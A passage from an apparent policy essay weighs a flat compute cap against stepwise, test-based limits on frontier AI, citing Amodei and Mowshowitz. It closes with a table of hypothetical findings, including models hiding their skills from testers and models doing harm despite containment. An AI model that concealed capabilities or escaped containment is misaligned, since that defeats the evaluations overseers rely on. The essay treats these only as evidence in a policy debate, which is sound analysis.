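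Both companies acknowledge the problem of competition. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it calls a real competitive cost, without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar standards. Amodei writes that six weeks is substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mowshowitz doubts that mandatory audits and tests would do much to constrain a company determined to satisfy only their wording. He also reports that evaluators inside the laboratories have not received the full access the companies promised. Those doubts apply to any rule that lets a developer continue after passing a test. Under a flat cap, inspectors check compute, which is easier to verify than whether a developer tested a model honestly.

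Amodei rejects a pause mostly for reasons unrelated to where the danger point lies. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He also believes that pausing made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning dangerous ones. He writes that researchers can learn an almost endless amount from today's models, and that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

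That argument gives some support to a temporary cap now, since researchers could study existing models without training larger ones. Amodei would answer that slower progress can provide time for this research without letting others take the lead. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company took part. If he would, his disagreement with advocates of a cap is mainly about enforcement; otherwise, it rests on his confidence that developers can manage what they find as they go.

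### Evidence that would favour each policy

The table lists findings that would strengthen the case for each policy. "Neither" marks findings that would support some other response, or no general limit on scale.

| Finding | Policy it would support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous skills go from absent to strong within one ordinary step in scale, with no earlier rise in partial scores | Flat cap | Tests of the previous model would give no warning |
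| Larger models do serious harm during training or isolated testing, despite the best available containment | Flat cap | Developers could not safely train a model in order to test it |
| Models conceal skills even when testers finetune them with good demonstrations | Flat cap | A good test result would no longer be evidence of safety |
| Forecasts of dangerous skills, recorded in advance, prove accurate over several times the usual step | Stepwise limits | Developers could stop before the danger point |
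| When testers find an unexpected skill, tests of older models regularly show that it was already growing one step earlier | Stepwise limits | A broad search at each step could find unnamed skills in time |
| Better elicitation reveals a catastrophic skill in models of today's size | Neither | Both policies would permit a dangerous scale, so security, restrictions on use or a much lower limit would be needed |
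| New methods produce dangerous skills with a small fraction of today's compute | Neither, if the limit is in FLOP | Developers could reach the danger point without breaking the limit |
| Developers repeatedly find and contain dangerous skills before any harm, including skills nobody predicted | Neither | Not knowing the danger point would no longer be a strong reason to limit scale |
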